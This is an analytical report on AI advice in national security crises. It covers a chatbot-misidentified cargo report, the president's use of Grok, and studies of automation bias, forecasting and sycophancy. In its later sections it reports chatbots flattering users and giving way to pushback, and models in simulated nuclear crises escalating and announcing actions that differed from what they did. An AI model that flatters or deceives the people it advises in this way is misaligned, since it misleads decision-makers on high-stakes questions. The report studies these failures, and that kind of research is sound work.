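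Commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN, which cited two sources as saying that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third source said that military planes were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material, and the boarding did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

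CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not comment. It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have misread an ambiguous item, such as a pump or a metal alloy with both civilian and nuclear uses, which is an error a specialist could have caught. Or it may have invented something that matched nothing on the list, which anyone who read the manifest could have caught.

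Human analysts have made a very similar mistake. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it, and it waited in the Gulf region for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but there was no war, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that the 2026 report "almost started" one. But in 1993 the two governments had time to negotiate an inspection, whereas in 2026 the United States was already fighting in the region and planned to put armed men on board.

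The ship report lost information at each stage. A person could read and question the manifest, but the chatbot turned it into a conclusion, and the formatting made that conclusion look like a trained analyst's considered judgement. In 1962 Kennedy's photo interpreters could show him how they got from the film to an object's length, and from the length to a type of missile. The commanders who received the ship report apparently saw only the conclusion, and had no reason to think that the steps before it were missing.

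A further problem would arise if analysts routinely ran manifests through such a system. Suppose one manifest in 10,000 really lists nuclear components, and the system always spots it but wrongly flags one innocent manifest in a hundred. Out of 10,000 manifests, it would flag the real one and about 100 others. Each flag would then have only about a 1 percent chance of being correct, even though the system is right 99 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why rare and alarming findings usually need a second look. Experienced analysts may become less inclined to take one, however. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage them from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions.

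### A private answer and an official report

| | Grok and Venezuela | The Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the chatbot | The president | An analyst |
| What it was for | A forecast of public reaction | Identifying cargo |
| What the decision-maker saw | The chatbot's own answer | A standard intelligence report |
| Did the decision-maker know that AI was involved? | Yes | Not until the late check |
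| Could anyone have checked it in time? | Only in part, from what was known of Venezuelan opinion | Yes, against the original intelligence |
| Known effect on the operation | None established | Troops and aircraft prepared for a boarding |
| Public evidence | One official who was present, and others on Trump's reaction | Four anonymous sources |

Trump knew he was talking to a machine and could have discounted its answer for that reason. The commanders could not, because the report looked like any other. They probably trusted it as they trusted Special Operations Command's analysts, assuming that a person had weighed the evidence.

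The ship report, by contrast, went to many people, and some of them eventually looked into it. It was dangerous because its readers did not know where it came from, and the danger ended once they found out. Trump knew his answer came from Grok, but the source was hidden from everyone whose job was to advise him on Venezuela. Nobody outside the Oval Office could look into the answer, and intelligence officers could not tell him what it left out because they did not know he had received it. Joan Quigley's advice had reached the Reagan White House in much the same way.

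The late check on the ship was also partly luck. According to CNN, officials decided shortly before the operation to investigate further, and it is not known why. If they had been busier that day, the boarding might have gone ahead.

### Trump and his own agencies on Iran

Trump was much less impressed by his intelligence agencies' assessment of Iran's nuclear programme. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate the agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. That June, after Israel attacked Iran, a reporter reminded Trump of her testimony. "I don't care what she said," he replied, adding that he thought Iran had been very close to having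 a weapon. A few days later he said she was wrong.

Gabbard then said that the media had taken her testimony out of context, and that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. Her two statements are compatible, since the first was about what Iran had decided and the second about what it could do. Trump's position was more defensible than his dismissal of her made it sound. A president may reasonably think that a country so close to a bomb is dangerous whether or not it has decided to build one, especially if he doubts that his agencies would learn of the decision in time. Trump could have accepted the estimate and argued that the risk was still too high. Instead he said that the estimate was wrong, without publicly giving evidence against it.

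American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and Trump announced that they had been obliterated. In an early assessment that leaked two days after the strikes, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that they had set the nuclear programme back by only months. The White House called the assessment flat-out wrong. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, fairly pointed out that the agency had low confidence in this first report, which was written before anyone could inspect the tunnels. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said that new intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair. In August Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Pentagon gave no detailed reason, so the leaked assessment may not have been the cause, but other analysts could easily have concluded that it was.

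When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Trump said the aim was to remove imminent threats. In March Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Trump said he had always thought Kent weak on security. The next day Gabbard stated in written testimony that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since to rebuild it. Her account supported what Trump had said in 2025 but made it harder to argue that Iran's nuclear work was an urgent danger in 2026. When senators pressed her, she said that only the president could determine what was an imminent threat.

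A simple explanation for these cases is that Trump accepted advice that suited his plans, whatever its source, as many of his predecessors did. They don't show that he trusts machines more than agencies, because the questions were different and he appears to have acted in line with the CIA's view of Rodríguez. Grok's answer matched what he already believed. He had regarded Maduro as illegitimate since his first term, and he announced the raid as bringing an "outlaw dictator" to justice, according to the transcript Senate Democrats published as *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela* (2026).

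Keren Yarhi-Milo, whose study of Chamberlain, Carter and Reagan found that leaders favour vivid personal impressions, warned in TIME in November 2026 that AI repeats leaders' own assumptions back to them with apparent authority. Sycophancy, which researchers have measured in chatbots, may be part of the reason, but the way a leader words a question can have the same effect even when the chatbot is not sycophantic. Trump's question, as TIME reported it, assumed that the capture would succeed, so an honest answer could still leave out the risk that the raid would fail or that the capture would change little.

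Aides can echo a leader too, but leaders usually know that aides want to please. A chatbot has no career to protect, so its agreement can look like an outside opinion. Trump's assumption about Venezuelan opinion happened to be well founded, and Grok's answer was reasonable, but he could not have told from the answer alone whether it reflected the evidence or the way he had asked. He could easily have tested this by asking for the strongest reasons to expect a hostile reaction, or by having someone who did not know the plan ask a neutral question about Maduro's support. A chatbot can argue the opposing case in a minute, while Israel's devil's advocate office takes days, but this helps only if the leader wants to hear it.

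### The dispute over the transcripts

On 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had been using Grok for official duties and to tell him to keep the records. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, reported that they made the letter public on 30 October and wanted a briefing by 11 November. The letter also covered his staff and other chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. The midterm elections were days away, and the letter was plainly also a campaign document. As members of the minority, Raskin and Garcia could not compel an answer.

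Their legal argument rests on the Presidential Records Act, under which the United States owns the documents that a president creates or receives in the course of official duties. On a plain reading, a typed question about seizing a foreign leader and the reply to it both fit that definition. Trump's questions about his legacy are a less clear case, because the law exempts purely private material. There may also be a practical obstacle if the session took place on Musk's own account, since the fullest record could then be on his company's servers and not in the White House.

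The Democrats gave three reasons for concern besides the history books. One was that a president had relied on a technology that makes mistakes, and they cited the Chinese ship. Another was security, because Trump had apparently told a privately owned system about a secret operation. They noted that the Justice Department had charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal. The security objection holds even if Grok's answer was excellent, since the question alone revealed what the president was considering.

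They also argued that a chatbot's owner can change its answers. Musk had promised to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" to correct it, and after his engineers adjusted Grok in July 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". He also has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's main backers. The letter offers no evidence that anyone tampered with the answer about Venezuela, and an answer favourable to the raid would have been unlikely to please Beijing. The general point about owners is stronger, because a private businessman controlled the source and was in the room while the president consulted it, whereas in Rome the Senate controlled the priests who read the Sibylline Books.

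The letter also suggests that overreliance on AI may have contributed to the administration's wider mistakes, such as the war with Iran, but it offers no evidence that AI influenced the decision to go to war. The demand to keep the transcripts is sensible either way. They would show whether Trump asked a neutral or a leading question and whether he asked what could go wrong. They would also show how many other forecasts Grok made that day, so that all of them could be compared with events.

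### Rules for checking what a chatbot produces

Standards adopted after the Iraq failure require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and separate evidence from assumptions. If those standards applied to the ship report, it should have explained how the analyst had identified the cargo, but it isn't clear whether they cover a quick report from a military command. Presidents have no equivalent standards, so nothing obliged Trump to have anyone check Grok's answer.

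In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without enough warning to the reader. The ship report also drew on a manifest and intercepts, and an analyst had handled it, so its author could have argued that it was not based "solely" on AI and that the ban did not apply. Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, and it is unclear whether the prohibition was still in force when the analyst sent the report. The ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 call for human judgement and for AI whose methods people can trace, but they do not specify what an analyst must check before sending out a report.

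The Pentagon was meanwhile pushing its staff to adopt AI faster. In January 2026, a few months before the ship incident, Hegseth launched an acceleration strategy and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China. That is a serious argument for using AI to sort through more intelligence than people can read, but a weak one for skipping a check before a boarding, because rereading a manifest takes far less time than launching aircraft.

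With a label, commanders would have known that the ship report involved a chatbot, but readers may stop noticing such labels once most reports have them. Attaching the manifest lines the identification was based on would probably help more, because a second person could then read them.

That depends on having people who can check. The House Democrats also cited a Bloomberg investigation that attributed an American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed at least 123 children, partly to overreliance on AI. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused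 on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

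## Experiments on AI advice: who trusts it and how accurate it is

Trained people seem to accept bad advice from a machine less often than untrained people, but the evidence comes from cadets, not commanders or presidents. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Their study is one of very few experiments to measure how military personnel respond when an AI system is wrong.

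### Cadets and civilians

The civilians came from an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who in 2022 surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and in the cities of China and Russia. Their *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports that people who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the best informed. West Point teaches every cadet about AI and military technology, so cadets should be further along this curve. But officers might also do worse than civilians, since they work under time pressure and may defer to a machine that promises greater accuracy.

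Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was correct.

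In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by looking carefully at the picture. Even so, civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of the rounds in which it gave advice, right or wrong, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was untested (4.6 percent), but this made little difference to civilians.

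Cadets and civilians had almost the same rate of algorithm aversion, 44.4 and 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice from a machine much more often than they accept bad advice, but this looks too strong. The researchers say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals fit all the AI-advised rounds better. If so, and if about half the recommendations were correct, a rate of 44 percent means that nearly nine in ten correct recommendations did not change the participant's answer. Many of those participants had presumably given the right answer already, since the cadets got 77 percent right in practice, so they were agreeing with the AI rather than rejecting its advice.

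Algorithm aversion can be dangerous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They were much better at the task itself; the civilians got only 52 percent right in practice, about what guessing would produce. The statistical adjustment should remove some of that advantage. But once the researchers controlled for group, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed bad advice, which counts against the theory that West Point's AI teaching made the difference. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. And fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit.

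The study is weak evidence about heads of government. A cadet could check the AI's answer against a picture, but a president who asks whether an enemy will attack has nothing similar to look at. Presidents also have strong opinions of their own and aides who decide what reaches them. The experiment also could not measure the error of doing nothing because a machine gave no warning, which would be the more likely failure before a surprise attack.

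### What officials ask for

Senior officials have told researchers that they would want much more than a verdict from an AI system. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), an Alan Turing Institute study for two British intelligence bodies, Hughes, Carter and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. In January 2024 the researchers also ran an exercise on election security for 16 senior officials from several departments, using invented results from an imaginary but technically plausible AI system.

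The officials questioned these results much more closely than they would ordinary intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning they could not follow, and they wanted corroboration from sources a person could interpret. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain why it had happened. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action. Only a minority asked about the system's past performance or how its developers had trained it.

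Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce the technical measures of a model's reliability to a single rating, which would help determine the likelihood and confidence stated in the final report. Most participants thought the report needed to include little more than a note that AI had contributed. This relies on an analyst having done the checking, the step that failed in the report on the Chinese ship. But ministers may not be able to handle much more detail. Britain's public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled to understand statistics and charts from his scientific advisers.

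An American exercise from the same period produced similar reactions. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a Carnegie Endowment workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through a scenario of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and predicted the consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow a crisis decision down, because people would need time to authenticate its output.

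They also saw a risk of groupthink. One participant compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, since junior people might hesitate to contradict it. They were concerned too that the department with the best system, probably the Pentagon, would gain influence over the others.

Both exercises date from a time when few participants would have used AI for serious work. The participants were reacting to imaginary systems, and the British officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became familiar. That may already have happened by December 2025, when Trump spent hours with Grok.

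More recent proposals would use AI to question leaders. In Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), two teachers at the US Army's staff college call for a "Chief Skeptic", an AI that would make leaders put numbers on their beliefs and weigh rival explanations. They think it would have dismantled the case for war in Iraq by arguing that Saddam might be bluffing. It might have raised that possibility, but it would have had the same false reports from the informant Curveball as everyone else. The article reports no test of the idea.

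### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also studied how AI models act when they play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash command rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

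At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Payne reports that tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games, and that 76 percent reached threats of a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. The 95 percent figure may be slightly too high because it covers every action at or above the level of tactical use on Payne's scale. Some of the higher levels are threats, so a game could count even if no weapon was used.

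| Model | Reached the level of tactical use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 8 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 6 of 12 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because accidents generated by the software escalated an already extreme attack. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after nuclear threats and strikes only a quarter of the time.

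GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical use in 17 percent of games and never beat another model. With one, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. Tests using only open-ended games would have made it look very cautious. Payne concedes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, some of which also involved threats to a regime's survival, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

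The models predicted their opponents' moves fairly well on average but missed some of the most important ones. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger action than it took. Gemini noted that this "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, yet it predicted only a threat, and the game ended in nuclear war. Some Israelis similarly discounted warnings in 1973 because earlier alarms had not been followed by an attack.

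There are good reasons not to treat these games as samples of AI advice. The models were playing characters, including a leader with a taste for risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, so the models may have produced what a leader in a thriller would do. A chatbot advising a real president would have a different task and could well recommend restraint. The scenarios also rewarded winning, and most games ended in the total defeat of one side. Payne calls the games deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions.

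No people played the same games, so the results can't show that the models were more warlike than human players. The American officials in Pauly's Cold War games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but they faced different scenarios. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. He reports that the models were more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. That sensitivity is probably the finding most relevant to advice. Fourteen appearances per model is a small sample, as with the SIGMA games, and developers have since released stronger models.

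### AI against skilled human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments are better evidence of AI's value as an adviser, because the forecasts can be checked against what happened. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people identified by their exceptional records in earlier tournaments.

Many tournaments use the Brier score, the average squared error, where lower is better. Suppose an AI system gives an 80 percent chance that two countries will sign a ceasefire this month, and a human forecaster gives 60 percent. If the countries sign, the AI scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the human scores 0.16. If they don't, the AI scores 0.64 and the human 0.36. The bolder forecast improves the score less when it is right than it worsens the score when it is wrong.

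*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reported that superforecasters, the best human forecasters, were still clearly ahead of every model on ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test. Their difficulty-adjusted score was 0.081, roughly equivalent to assigning a 72 percent probability to the right answer every time.

By July 2026 several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The other questions come from databases of things like share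 prices and armed clashes, where being able to look up a lot of data helps a machine more.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those people would have done on later questions. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from the company, adds that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually beat the human score by luck. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem with the 2024 baseline and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

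Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids that problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. Its tournaments compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Under Metaculus's own scoring rule, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
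|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that the remaining gap was far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Averaging helps only when the individual forecasters are good, which matters to any official considering polling a dozen chatbots.

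In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI system had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. The evidence supports this for the best AI systems, though the results from ForecastBench and the Metaculus team contests look more like a tie than a win.

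It is less certain how good AI forecasters are at geopolitics. In spring 2026 the Metaculus questions covered geopolitics and nuclear risk, but also car sales and company flotations, and Metaculus broke down the results by question format, not subject. The bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers but lost on yes-or-no questions, the kind a leader usually asks about an attack. The samples were small. One expert, de Neufville (2026), recalls in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he argued language models could not compete with the best people on political questions. He now thinks the two are close. He has a stake in this because he works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, but changing his mind also meant retracting a published opinion.

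A president who opens an ordinary chatbot is not consulting one of the winning systems. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general model with extra software that guides it through a long research process. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander estimated in November that ordinary chatbots were about six months behind the specialised systems, so this difference may soon matter less.

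### Why crises are harder to score

Wars and coups are rare, and a forecaster can get an excellent score on rare events without being useful. Suppose four forecasters each assess 100 border disputes, two of which become wars within the year.

| What the forecaster says | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every dispute | 0.0200 |
| 2% for every dispute | 0.0196 |
| 20% for ten disputes, including both that become wars, and 0% for the rest | 0.0160 |
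| 20% for ten disputes, including one that becomes a war, and 0% for the rest | 0.0200 |

All four scores look very good compared with the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The third forecaster is by far the most useful, because a government could concentrate on ten disputes instead of a hundred, but the score improves by only 0.004. Missing a single war cancels that gain and gives the fourth forecaster the same score as someone who always says that nothing will happen. It would take many years of wars to tell these forecasters apart with any confidence.

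Researchers can't easily avoid this problem by testing AI models on old crises, because the models' training data includes how those crises ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore an outcome does not reliably produce the forecasts it would make without that knowledge. It also cites a test in which models changed their forecasts too little and too inconsistently when given new evidence. That would be a serious weakness in a crisis, when the evidence can change by the hour.

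Leaders also need forecasts of what would happen under each policy they are considering, which tournaments have hardly tested. In 1964, for example, Johnson needed to know what Hanoi would do if he bombed the North and what it would do if he did not. Alexander lists such conditional questions among the main challenges left for AI forecasting. They are hard to score because only one of the policies is ever carried out, so no one can check the forecast for the other.

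A good record can make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An AI forecaster that was right about twenty elections and trade disputes might therefore get less scrutiny on a question about war, where its record is least informative.

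### Flattery and the wording of questions

The tournaments also asked the AI models neutral questions, while a leader's question often reveals the answer the leader wants. SycEval, a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and colleagues at Stanford, tested three chatbots for sycophancy by asking them mathematical and medical questions and then disputing their answers. The chatbots gave way in about 58 percent of cases, usually changing a wrong answer to a right one, but in about 15 percent of all cases they ended up with a wrong answer.

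Another Stanford team, led by Myra Cheng, reported in 2025 that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In its experiments, participants rated the flattering answers as better and put more trust in the models that gave them. If leaders react the same way, they will prefer the chatbot that agrees with them. But these studies dealt with textbook questions and personal disputes, so they don't measure how much a president's stated opinion would change a forecast about war.

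Payne's deadlines are only indirect evidence about wording, because they changed the situation as well as its description. A president's staff could easily test wording directly, as Friedman did with officials. They could ask a chatbot a question and its reverse in separate sessions, and see how far the two probabilities were from adding up to 100 percent.

Metaculus uses a standard prompt for its own bots. Before giving a probability, a bot must state how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then describe one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. Metaculus also instructs the bots to give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for most questions, but it could lead a bot to underestimate the chance of a surprise attack.

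### Evidence about leaders themselves

None of these studies included a head of government or a serving minister. The 16 British officials came closest, but they responded to a fictional system in a single session. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with mid- and late-career officers, who may rely on AI more or less than cadets do.

An experiment on senior people would need to record what they believe before they see the advice. A researcher could ask generals how likely an invasion is, show them a forecast with its reasons, and ask again, telling some that the forecast came from an AI system and others that it came from analysts. Some forecasts would have to be bad, to test whether the generals notice. Friedman's survey of officials on defence-college courses suggests that this method is practical for colonels and generals.

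Presidents and prime ministers don't take those courses, so evidence about them will have to come from records of real decisions. Useful records would include the leader's exact question, the full answer, and what the leader thought before reading it. The transcript of Trump's session with Grok would provide the question and the answer.
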